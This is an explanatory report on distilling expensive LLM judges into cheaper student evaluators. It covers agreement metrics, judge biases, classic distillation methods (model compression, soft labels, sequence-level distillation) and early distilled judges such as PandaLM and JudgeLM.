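# Distilling expensive LLM judges into cheaper evaluator models

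## What an LLM judge does and why people copy it

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use one to assess free-form answers that no simple program can check, for instance when ranking chatbots on a benchmark or rewarding a model during training. Human ratings remain the standard against which researchers measure judges, but Biskupski and Kleber (2026) point out in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* that human review is too slow and costly to keep pace with the number of outputs. Strong judges are also expensive when there are many thousands of outputs to grade. Distilling a judge means training a smaller model, the student, to reproduce the verdicts of an expensive one, the teacher, so that the student can take over the grading.

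An LLM judge consists of a model and a prompt that contains the criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two chatbots had to calculate the total price of five novels at 20 dollars each, three history books at 30 and two philosophy books at 45. The first answered 115 dollars and the second 295. The judge was GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its prompt contained a loose rubric (the written criteria for a verdict) that listed helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and a few other qualities. The prompt also told GPT-4 to explain its comparison, then name the better answer or declare a tie. In its explanation, or rationale, GPT-4 correctly calculated the subtotals as 100, 90 and 90, but added them up to 295 instead of 280 and chose the second answer.

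The correct total is 280, so both answers were wrong. GPT-4 got 280 when the researchers gave it only the question, but when the prompt also included the two answers, it repeated a mistake from one of them. Its rationale still reads well, and a student model trained on this item would learn the error along with the format.

The bookstore case uses pairwise judging, in which the judge chooses the better of two answers. In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer on its own, say from 1 to 10. Pairwise judging gets expensive as the number of generators (the models under evaluation) grows, because eight generators form 28 pairs per question and twenty form 190. Pointwise judging needs only one call per answer, but it can miss small differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

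Either format can include a reference solution for the judge to compare with the answer. This prevents many errors like the one above. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders, and in 14 of the 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. The failures fell to 6 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem first, and to 3 when GPT-4 solved it in a separate call and the researchers pasted that solution into the judging prompt as a reference.

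The practice became common with the same 2023 work. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from writing to coding. Six chatbots answered them, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with these voters 85% of the time on the first turn, and the voters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Including ties, the figures were 66% and 63%.

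GPT-4's small lead in agreement does not make it a better judge than a person. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three voters who choose A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of voters agrees, while a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Any judge that tends to side with the majority will therefore agree with the voters more often than they agree with each other.

### Measuring a judge

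Agreement, the measure in those figures, is the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it can be misleadingly high when most items get the same verdict. If people pass 93 of 100 answers, a judge that passes every answer without reading it agrees with them on 93%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If P is the observed agreement and C the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

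κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

C is the product of the two judges' rates for each label, summed over the labels. People pass 93% of answers and fail 7%, while the lazy judge passes them all, so C = 0.93 × 1 + 0.07 × 0 = 0.93. This equals P, so kappa is zero. A judge that catches five of the seven bad answers and wrongly fails two good ones has an agreement of 96%, only three points higher. Its C is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87, and its kappa is about 0.69. On a common scale, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is considered moderate, from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

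For graded scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa that penalises a miss by the square of the number of levels it is off by, because plain kappa treats a miss by one level the same as a miss by four. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge matched the experts' combined label exactly on only 66.7% of items on a five-level scale, yet its weighted kappa was 0.84.

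Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scores every answer one point below the human score has a correlation of 1 with the human scores but never matches them. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) therefore used correlation only as a first filter. Of the 54 models it tested, 36 passed this filter, and 27 also passed a second test based on kappa.

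Pairwise judges should also be checked for consistency under swapping, which is the share of pairs on which the verdict stays the same when the two answers change places. In 2023, GPT-4 was consistent on 65% of pairs and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%, using pairs of answers that Zheng and colleagues had deliberately made very similar. Running the same prompt again does not replace this check. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found that Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, was almost perfectly repeatable (0.992 out of 1) but chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

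### How closely strong judges match people now

How closely an LLM judge agrees with people depends heavily on the task. Han and colleagues asked judges to compare an answer with a reference and give no, half or full credit. Human annotators agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.801, and the best model agreed with them at 0.813. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), where the judge sorted answers about little-known facts into three classes, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an agreement of 0.815 to 0.877 with human annotators. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), whose judge decides whether a response shows a described behaviour, reports agreement of 0.71 between the judge and a person and 0.76 between two people.

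Matters of preference are harder to judge. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, and the best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 85% and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance, but chance cannot explain all of it, because with three equally likely labels, 85% agreement would still give a kappa of about 0.78. The raw figure leaves out ties, and the kappa apparently includes them. On the same assumption about labels, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to roughly 67% agreement with ties counted, almost exactly GPT-4's level in 2023. Agreement seems to have risen very little in three years, even though models have improved, presumably because the people who supplied the labels disagree so often themselves.

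Two further results are evidence against treating current judges as interchangeable with people. *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo et al., 2026) tested how well five frontier models found serious errors in how-to instructions. The models matched the human majority on 76.5% to 83.0% of items, while individual annotators matched their fellow annotators on 84.7% to 88.5%. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan et al., 2026) reexamined three software engineering benchmarks. Studies in that field usually score the judge against the median of several human ratings, then compare that score with how well individual humans match each other. This favors the judge, because the median is less noisy than any one rating. The paper corrected for this by holding out each human rater in turn and scoring that rater against the median of the rest. On that basis, the best judge from each original study fell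 below the human baseline overall, and newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, brought no consistent improvement.

LLM judges can agree well with experts on average and still do poorly on some tasks. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found a median kappa of 0.78 between judges and experts across ten studies. One judge it covers, Claude Opus 4.6, also had a kappa of 0.78 when checking medical concepts, but this dropped to 0.24 when the concepts had been altered.

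### Common biases

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. It varies widely between models. In Norman and colleagues' audit, the first answer's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 19 for Qwen3 8B. The usual remedy is to run every pair in both orders and count a win only if the same answer wins both times, which doubles the number of calls.

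Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer longer answers regardless of their quality. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by adding a rephrased copy of the list each one contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%. In 2026 Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used a single pairwise prompt and warn against generalising from it.

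LLM judges still show self-preference, a tendency to favour outputs that the same model wrote. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from physicians and then rank all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, and all eight models favoured their own answers. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no such effect under blind conditions in a task designed to remove differences in writing style. The effect returned when they labelled an item as the judge's own, even if the label was false. The two studies suggest that familiar style accounts for much of self-preference when authorship is hidden, though neither settles the question.

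### Why people make copies

The obvious reason to copy an LLM judge is to save money, though smaller models also run faster. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues worried that GPT-4 would become expensive as evaluations multiplied, and they trained Vicuna-13B, an open model, as a cheaper judge. They used 20,000 human votes rather than GPT-4's verdicts, so this was not yet distillation. After training, Vicuna kept the same verdict in 65% of cases when the order of the two answers was swapped, up from about 16%, and its agreement with people reached 85.5%, excluding ties.

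Using a judge through a company's API (the interface for sending requests to a hosted model) means sending the company every question and answer to be graded, which is a privacy risk when the material is confidential. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, give this risk as a reason to use local judges. They also cite the opacity of hosted models, which makes evaluations hard to reproduce.

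Hosted models also change, sometimes without notice, and providers eventually shut them down. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company gave developers three months' notice before removing chatgpt-4o-latest from its API on February 17, 2026. The trade site Private DevOps reports that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 is due to shut down on December 11, 2026. This is a serious problem for benchmarks, since scores from two different judges are not comparable. A student model with downloadable weights stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file.

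A distilled copy may not be necessary, because a small model may do the job without training. Biskupski and Kleber found that Qwen2.5 14B, with a suitable prompt, agreed well with human labels on basic quality and safety checks. Whether that is enough depends on the task. In Norman and colleagues' test, the untrained Qwen3 8B had a kappa of 0.41 on MT-Bench, not far below the 0.49 of Claude Opus 4.6. On JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct, Qwen scored 0.29 and Claude 0.88, which is the kind of gap a distilled judge has to close.

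### The recipe

Most projects follow the same four steps.

1. Collect outputs. The developers gather questions and have a range of generators answer them, weak models as well as strong ones, so that the student meets many kinds of mistake.
2. Have the teacher label them. The teacher receives each output with the rubric and returns a verdict, often with a rationale. The label can be a single decision or a probability for each possible decision.
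3. Fine-tune the student. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developers train the small model further until it reproduces the teacher's outputs. The prompt should look the same in training as it will in use. The team behind *StepBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI agents understand procedures, generated both with the same code for this reason. Their student, a Qwen3 8B trained on GPT-5's verdicts, does all of the benchmark's final grading.
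4. Test the student against people, on items that it has not met in training.

Developers who skip the human labels and report only how often the student matches its teacher don't know how often the student matches people. Suppose the verdict is pass or fail, the teacher matches people on 85% of items, and the student matches the teacher on 90%. If the student differs from the teacher only where the teacher is wrong, it matches people on 95% of items. If it differs only where the teacher is right, it matches them on 75%. The student matches its teacher on 90% of items in both cases, so developers need human labels to distinguish them.

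## Three experiments that founded distillation: 2006, 2015 and 2016

Training a small model on a large model's labels predates the LLM judge. Researchers developed the technique for classifiers and translation systems that were too slow or too big to put into a product. Three papers contain most of the methods developers now use to copy a judge.

### Compressing an ensemble

In the early 2000s the most accurate classifiers were often ensembles, sets of hundreds or thousands of models that vote on each prediction or average their outputs. The models' mistakes partly cancel out, but every prediction requires running all the models. *Using a Neural Network to Approximate an Ensemble of Classifiers* had proposed training one neural network to imitate an ensemble. Cristian Bucilă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil turned this into a general method in *Model Compression* (2006). They had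 the ensemble label a large amount of unlabelled data, then trained a small neural network on the labelled data. The network can have a completely different structure from the ensemble, because it only has to produce the same outputs.

The ensemble's own training set is usually too small for training a network to imitate the ensemble, because a network trained on a few thousand examples tends to memorise them. The ensemble can label any number of new inputs, but for many problems none were available, so Bucilă and colleagues generated synthetic ones.

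Made-up inputs have to resemble real ones. Suppose the data is a table of patients. If a program fills in each column independently, it will produce four-year-olds with three children and a pension. The student would then use up much of its limited capacity on copying the ensemble's answers about people who don't exist. The authors' generator, MUNGE, avoids this by mixing each example with its closest neighbour. The blog post *Model Compression and MUNGE* implements it in a short Python program. The steps are:

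1. Copy the training set without its labels.
2. For each example in the copy, find the most similar other example.
3. Go through the attributes one by one. With probability p, change the attribute in both examples; otherwise leave it alone.
4. If the attribute is a category, swap the two values. If it is a number, draw a new value for each example from a normal distribution centred on the other's old value. The standard deviation is the difference between the two old values divided by a parameter s.
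5. Repeat the whole pass k times, starting from a fresh copy each time, and pool the results. This gives k times as many examples as the original set.

If two similar patients are aged 40 and 44 and s is 2, the standard deviation is 2. The first patient's new age will then probably fall between 42 and 46, and the second's between 38 and 42. If only one of them smokes, their records may also swap that value. Because the patients are similar, the new combinations of values are usually plausible.

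Bucilă and colleagues reported that their networks were far smaller and faster than the ensembles, usually without a significant loss of performance. A later experiment shows how much the result depends on the training inputs. In *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015), a thesis by George Papamakarios, the teacher was an ensemble of neural networks that recognised handwritten digits with 98.67% accuracy. The student had a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. Papamakarios trained this small network directly on the true labels, and also on the teacher's labels for real images, images from a generative model, and random noise.

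| Training inputs and labels | Accuracy, all training images available | Accuracy, 10% available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real images, true labels | 97.14% | 94.43% |
| Real images, teacher's labels | 97.46% | 94.63% |
| Generated images, teacher's labels | 97.60% | 96.64% |
| Random noise, teacher's labels | 91.98% | 85.04% |

The generated images made little difference when real images were plentiful, but they added two points when only a tenth of the real images were used. Noise was much worse in both cases, though surprisingly, a student trained only on labelled noise could correctly identify nine digits in ten.

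Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Simple Models for Tabular Data via Augmented Distillation*, give a bound that describes the trade-off. Let p be the distribution of real inputs and q that of the synthetic ones, and let m be the number of synthetic inputs. Then, with high probability,

gap on real inputs ≤ gap on synthetic inputs + √((V − log δ) / m) + ‖p − q‖₁

The "gap" is the average difference between student and teacher, V grows with the student's flexibility, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. More synthetic data shrinks the middle term but not the last one, which measures how unrealistic the data is.

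Fakoor and colleagues also tested MUNGE itself, adding ten synthetic rows for every real one. On problems with more than two classes, the best small model reached 80.80% accuracy with ordinary training and 82.80% with MUNGE. The teacher reached 83.84%, so MUNGE closed about two thirds of the gap.

### Soft labels and temperature

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They argued that a classifier's most useful output is often the probability it gives to wrong answers. A good image classifier gives a photo of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. A soft label, which lists a probability for every class, gives the student information about which classes resemble each other that the hard label "BMW" leaves out.

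Well-trained classifiers are very confident. One handwritten 2 might get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another 2 might get the reverse. Probabilities that small have almost no influence on training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened the probabilities before training on them.

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and turns the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

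qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a pairwise judge gives "A wins" a logit of 6, "tie" 3 and "B wins" 0. At T = 1 the exponentials are 403.4, 20.1 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At T = 3 the logits are divided by 3 to give 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The order stays the same, but the student now gets a strong signal that a tie was the more likely alternative. On another pair, the judge might give "tie" a logit of 0 and "B wins" 3, with "A wins" still at 6. The hard label would again be "A wins", but the main alternative would be a win for B.

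The student trains on a loss with two parts. Both use cross-entropy, H(p, q) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ, which for a given p is smallest when q equals p:

L = α · T² · H(teacher at T, student at T) + (1 − α) · H(correct label, student at 1)

The first part trains the student to match the teacher's soft labels, and the second trains it to match the correct answers, where the developers have them. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a much lower weight on the second part. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

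The factor T² keeps the two parts in balance. Training adjusts each of the student's logits zᵢ in proportion to the slope of the loss. If the teacher's logits are vᵢ, its probabilities pᵢ and the number of classes N, the slope of the soft part without the T² is

(1/T) · (qᵢ − pᵢ) ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ) / (N · T²)

The approximation holds at high temperatures, where exp(x) is close to 1 + x, and it assumes that both sets of logits average zero. One factor of 1/T comes from the softmax dividing the logits by T, and the other from the high temperature flattening both distributions, which shrinks the difference between them.

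If the student in the judge example starts with equal probabilities for all three verdicts, the slope for "A wins" is −0.111 at T = 3 and −0.0011 at T = 30. Without a correction, raising the temperature tenfold would cut the influence of the soft labels to about a hundredth. Multiplying the slopes by T² makes them nearly equal, at −1.00 and −1.01.

The same approximation shows that at very high temperatures distillation amounts to matching the teacher's logits with a squared error. Hinton and colleagues credit Caruana's group with that method. But Fakoor and colleagues describe the 2006 students as trained on probabilities, and Papamakarios attributes logit matching to a 2014 paper by Ba and Caruana, so the 2015 paper probably conflated the 2006 and 2014 work. At lower temperatures, distillation largely ignores classes to which the teacher assigns very low probability, which helps when the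 student is too small to copy everything. Students with at least 300 units per layer did about equally well at any temperature above 8, while one with 30 units per layer did best between 2.5 and 4.

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. A large network with two layers of 1,200 units, trained with strong regularisation (measures against memorising) and slightly shifted copies of the images, made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network with 800 units per layer, trained with neither, made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the small network to match the large one's soft labels at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors. Distillation therefore closed 91% of the gap between the two networks, even though the small network's training images included no shifted copies.

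They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on its 1,010 threes. Most of the errors occurred because a single number, the student's bias for the class "3", was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. They chose the new value using the test set, so that result is somewhat inflated. Still, the student had learned to recognize a 3 entirely from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher had assigned to images of other digits.

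The second experiment used a speech recogniser with 85 million parameters, a version of the one in Android voice search. The researchers trained ten copies from different starting weights, averaged their predictions and distilled the average into one model of the original size. Frame accuracy is the share of short audio slices a model classifies correctly, and word error rate measures mistakes in the final transcript.

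| System | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single model | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled single model | 60.8% | 10.7% |

The distilled model kept 86% of the ensemble's gain in frame accuracy with a tenth of the computation. The ensemble itself improved transcript accuracy by only 0.2 points.

A third result matters more for anyone with few labels. A model trained on hard labels for 3% of the speech data peaked at 44.5% frame accuracy, then got worse as it memorised its examples. A model trained on soft labels for the same 3% settled at 57.0%, close to the 58.9% reached with hard labels for all the data. The teacher that produced the soft labels had learned from the full set, so the comparison isn't quite even, but distillation is meant to pass on what the teacher knows.

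### From single words to whole sentences

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had to decide what "matching the teacher" should mean for a translation system, which produces a sentence one word at a time instead of choosing among ten answers as a digit classifier does.

One option is to treat each word as a separate classification. In word-level distillation, the student goes through a human translation and at each position j matches the teacher's probabilities for the next word:

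L = −Σⱼ Σₖ q(tⱼ = k | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁) · log p(tⱼ = k | s, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

Here s is the source sentence, t is the translation, k runs over the vocabulary, q is the teacher and p is the student. During training, the preceding words always come from the human translation, but in use the student has to continue from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the sentence.

Kim and Rush wanted the student to match the teacher's probabilities for complete translations instead. The loss looks simple:

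L = −Σₜ q(t | s) · log p(t | s)

The sum runs over every possible translation, though. With their 50,000-word vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of twenty words. They simplified it in two steps. First they replaced the teacher's distribution with its single most probable translation, giving that one a probability of 1 and all others 0. Finding the most probable translation is also infeasible, so they used beam search, which builds a sentence word by word and keeps only the few best partial versions at each step. If ŷ is the sentence that beam search returns, every other term disappears:

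L ≈ −log p(ŷ | s)

This is the ordinary loss for training a translation model, with the teacher's sentence in place of the human one. The developers run the teacher over the source sentences, save its translations and train the student on them. *Explaining Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation as Data-Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) treats the method as a way of creating training data, which makes the method closely related to the 2006 work.

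The approximation worked, although it seems crude. Kim and Rush found that the teacher's chosen sentence accounted for only 1.3% of its probability for English–German and 2.3% for Thai–English. The table gives scores in BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Greedy" means taking the most probable word at each step, without beam search. The English–German teacher had 221 million parameters and its student 84 million; the Thai–English teacher had 47 million and its student 8 million.

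| Model | English–German, greedy | English–German, beam | Thai–English, greedy | Thai–English, beam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 17.7 | 19.5 | 14.3 | 15.7 |
| Student, no distillation | 14.7 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 |
| Student, word-level | 15.4 | 17.7 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| Student, sequence-level | 18.9 | 19.0 | 12.8 | 13.4 |
| Student, both | 18.7 | 18.9 | 13.7 | 14.2 |

Sequence-level distillation was clearly better than word-level distillation on English–German, and the student no longer needed beam search. On the smaller Thai–English set, word-level distillation was slightly better with beam search, and combining the two methods worked best.

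On a graphics processor, the student with greedy decoding translated 1,051 words per second, about ten times as many as the teacher with beam search, which translated 102. The teacher translated 426 words per second with greedy decoding, so dropping beam search made translation about four times faster, and the smaller model made it another two and a half times faster. The student also ran on a Samsung smartphone, at 8.8 words per second, but Kim and Rush could not open the teacher on the phone.

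Their explanation is that a small model does better when it copies one good translation than when it spreads its capacity over all the possible ones. The distilled English–German student gave 16.9% of its probability to its greedy translation, compared with 0.9% for the same model without distillation. Distillation improved the student's translations but made it much worse at predicting what human translators had written. Its perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text less probability, rose from 8.2 to 22.7, so its probabilities had become a poorer guide to other ways of translating a sentence.

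### How the three methods apply to judges

Developers who copy a judge rarely need anything like MUNGE, since language models can generate as many realistic answers as needed. However, the last term of Fakoor and colleagues' bound still applies. A student trained on answers from weak chatbots may copy its teacher well on those answers but poorly on answers from newer models, and more verdicts on the weak chatbots' answers won't help.

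Hinton and colleagues owned their teacher and could read every logit. Soft labels are harder to get from a teacher behind an API, which usually returns only text, such as a paragraph of reasoning followed by "A is better". The practical choice is then to use Kim and Rush's method of saving the teacher's text and training the student to reproduce it. Supervised fine-tuning on a judge's outputs is sequence-level distillation with hard labels. JudgeLM used this method with 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts.

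Training only on the teacher's choices discards its uncertainty. Suppose a teacher would choose A with probability 0.95 on one pair and 0.55 on another. Both enter the training data as "A", so the student is trained to be equally confident in both. Based on Kim and Rush's student, a judge trained this way may also tend to be overconfident, which is a problem if its confidence is used to decide which items go to a more expensive judge.

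Repeated sampling recovers some of the teacher's uncertainty. The developers send the same item to the teacher n times, with the API's temperature above zero so that the verdicts can vary, and use the share of each verdict as a soft label. If the teacher's true probability for A is 0.7, ten calls give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.14, and halving that error takes forty calls. Since labelling happens only once, a few calls per item may be affordable even if forty are not. Half of the calls should show the answers in reverse order, so that position bias isn't mistaken for certainty.

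Even one sampled verdict per item can preserve some of the teacher's uncertainty across a large data set. Kim and Rush point out that the full sequence-level loss equals the average of −log p(t | s) over outputs sampled from the teacher. If a teacher chooses A 70% of the time on 1,000 similar pairs, about 300 of its sampled verdicts will be B, and a student that cannot tell the pairs apart will learn a probability near 0.7 for A. If the developers instead always take the teacher's most likely verdict, all 1,000 labels will be A and the student will learn a probability near 1. These labels are cleaner if the developers only want the verdict, but worse if they also want to know how sure the student should be.

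Some APIs also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens (the words or word pieces a model writes) at each position. For a pairwise judge, the developers use the probabilities at the position of the verdict. If "A" has 0.62, "B" 0.31 and "tie" 0.05, with the remaining 0.02 on irrelevant tokens, they divide by 0.98 and get 0.63, 0.32 and 0.05. For a judge that gives scores, they can take the weighted average, so probabilities of 0.1 for a 6, 0.5 for a 7 and 0.4 for an 8 give 7.3. Both methods need only one call to the judge. The developers can also apply a temperature T without the logits, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

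Token probabilities are less informative when the judge writes its rationale first. The probability of a verdict v for an item x is an average over all the rationales r that the teacher might write:

q(v | x) = Σᵣ q(r | x) · q(v | x, r)

One call gives only the last factor, for one rationale. Suppose the teacher's rationale favors A in seven out of ten calls, and its verdict matches the rationale with a probability of 0.99. A single call then gives a probability for A of 0.99 or 0.01, though the true figure is about 0.70. *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context* (2022) notes the general problem that if a teacher is too confident, its soft labels look like hard ones and lose their advantage. The developers can ask for the verdict before the rationale, or average the token probabilities over several calls.

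The benefit of soft labels probably depends on the number of possible verdicts. When Fakoor and colleagues ran MUNGE with both kinds of label, students reached 82.80% accuracy with soft labels and 81.04% with hard ones on problems with more than two classes, compared with 83.72% and 83.57% on two-class problems. These were small models trained on tables, so the numbers don't transfer directly, but they suggest that a pass/fail judge loses little accuracy from hard labels and a judge with a ten-point scale may lose more. The speech experiment also suggests that soft labels help most where labeled data is scarce. Soft labels don't protect the student from errors that the teacher makes with confidence.

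### Distilled translation metrics

Researchers distilled evaluators before anyone used LLMs as judges. BLEU only counts matching word sequences, so it can give a low score to a good translation that uses different words from the reference. Around 2020, it began to be replaced by learned metrics such as BLEURT and COMET, neural networks that take a reference translation and a machine translation and predict the score a person would give. In this report's terms, they are pointwise judges with a reference. Like other judges, they need a lot of compute, which is a problem because they often have to share hardware with the translation system they evaluate.

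In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues at Google (2021) compressed a metric of this type. They fine-tuned RemBERT, a multilingual model with 579 million parameters, on 479,000 human ratings of translations, then used it as the teacher for students with 30, 45 and 167 million parameters.

Like Bucilă and colleagues, they lacked data, because no large public collection of references paired with machine translations existed. So they took sentences from Wikipedia and imitated translation errors by replacing some words with a language model's guesses, translating sentences into English and back, or deleting words at random. This produced about 80 million pairs in 13 languages. The teacher scored each pair, and the students learned to predict the scores.

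Pu and colleagues then tested the students against human ratings. On translations out of English, the teacher's rank correlation with those ratings was 0.523.

| Training method | 30 million parameters | 167 million parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human ratings only | 36.9 | 43.8 |
| Teacher's scores, same sentences | 34.8 | 44.8 |
| Teacher's scores, Wikipedia pairs added | 39.1 | 47.3 |
| The same, with five specialised students | 40.1 | 48.4 |

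Replacing the human ratings with the teacher's scores on the same sentences hardly helped the larger student and hurt the smaller one. Most of the improvement came from the additional data, which only the teacher could label at that scale.

The last row uses separate students for five groups of languages, such as Germanic and Romance, so that no student has to handle all of them. With this setup, Pu and colleagues reached 92.6% of the teacher's performance using students that each have "only a third of its parameters". The five students together are larger than the teacher, but only one has to run at a time.

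The speedup was smaller than the reduction in size. The final system was 2.5 to 3 times faster than the original teacher, but much of that came from grouping sentences of similar length, which would have sped up the teacher as well. Distillation itself made the system about 1.5 times faster.

The results also changed when Pu and colleagues ranked whole translation systems instead of scoring single sentences. On translations into English, the specialised students with 30 million parameters scored 78.6 and the teacher scored 75.7. They suggest that the small number of systems and noisy ratings may explain this, or that ranking systems is a different task from scoring sentences. Developers who want a judge for a leaderboard should therefore test it on rankings as well as on single answers.

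## JudgeLM: 100,000 GPT-4 verdicts in a small model

PandaLM and JudgeLM, both from 2023, were among the first distilled LLM judges. Both apply Kim and Rush's sequence-level distillation to a teacher's verdicts.

### PandaLM

In *PandaLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) built a judge to help choose settings for fine-tuning language models, such as the learning rate and the number of passes over the data. At the time, most developers copied the settings of Alpaca, an early fine-tuned model from Stanford. Finding better settings means training many versions of a model and comparing more answers than people can read. Wang and colleagues tried 80 combinations of settings for each of five models and used PandaLM to choose the best. Human experts then compared each model trained with those settings to the same model trained with Alpaca's. Across 170 instructions, they preferred the PandaLM version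 on 79.8 and the Alpaca version on 25.2, on average.

Each training example has four inputs (an instruction, any further input, and two responses) and three outputs (a verdict, a short rationale, and a reference response that the teacher, GPT-3.5, writes itself). In one case, the instruction is to give an example of qualitative data, and the two responses are customer feedback and a customer review. GPT-3.5 called it a tie because both were correct and similar, and gave an interview transcript as its reference response.

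The instructions came from Alpaca's training set and the responses from five models with about 7 billion parameters each. GPT-3.5's verdict sometimes depended on the order of the responses, so Wang and colleagues discarded every example where swapping them changed the verdict. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, on the remaining 300,000 examples.

For the test set, three people independently labelled about 2,500 new pairs. Wang and colleagues dropped the pairs on which the labels diverged strongly and kept 999, with pairwise kappas between annotators of 0.85 to 0.88. Dropping those pairs makes the labels dependable, but it also makes the test easier than ordinary grading. In the three software benchmarks that He and colleagues reexamined, more than a third of the items fell short of high consensus on every criterion.

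PandaLM-7B matched the human labels on 59.26% of the test pairs, less than four points below its teacher, GPT-3.5, which matched 62.96%. GPT-4 matched 66.47%.

Wang and colleagues also trained a version on the verdicts alone, without rationales or references. Its accuracy was only 47.25%, the same score a judge would get by always choosing the second response, which wins in 472 of the 999 pairs. The training run probably failed, which is a simpler explanation than their conclusion that the extra text helps the model understand the task. Huang and colleagues later used PandaLM's data to train a classifier that outputs only a verdict. It reached 70.87% on the same test set, close to the 72.37% of a version that generated its verdicts as text.

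### JudgeLM's training data

In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) used GPT-4 as the teacher for a general judge of open-ended answers. They sampled 105,000 questions and tasks from four public collections and gathered answers from eleven open models, including LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. For each question, they drew two answers at random from a pool of the models' answers and the collection's reference answer.

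GPT-4 scored both answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, and explained the scores. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. GPT-4 also judged each pair a second time with the reference answer in the prompt. Zhu and colleagues used 100,000 questions for training and 5,000 for validation. They put the cost of the training labels at about $4,000, or four cents per question.

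The students were versions of Vicuna with 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters. Before training, Vicuna-13B failed to produce a pair of scores on 77% of the validation questions. After training, all three students produced a pair of scores on every question.

In one example, a band called the Rosslyn Mountain Boys released two albums, and the models are asked how many it would have made with two more. One model answered "4". The other gave only the fragment "Rosslyn Mountain Boys produced". BLEU scored the correct answer 0 and the fragment 0.52, because the fragment shares words with the reference. JudgeLM scored them 10 and 1. Pairs this easy raise any judge's agreement with GPT-4.

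### Position, knowledge and format

Zhu and colleagues found three biases in their student models and proposed a remedy for each. They tested the remedies on the 7B student, trained on 3,500 examples, by measuring its agreement with GPT-4's verdicts on the validation set.

The first is position bias. Without a remedy, the student changed its verdict on 26.55% of pairs when the two answers were swapped. It favoured whichever answer came first on 19.83% of pairs and whichever came second on 6.72%. In one case, the task was to sort four flowers into categories. One answer did so and the other only repeated the list, but the student gave an 8 to whichever came first and a 6 to the other, with a plausible rationale each time.

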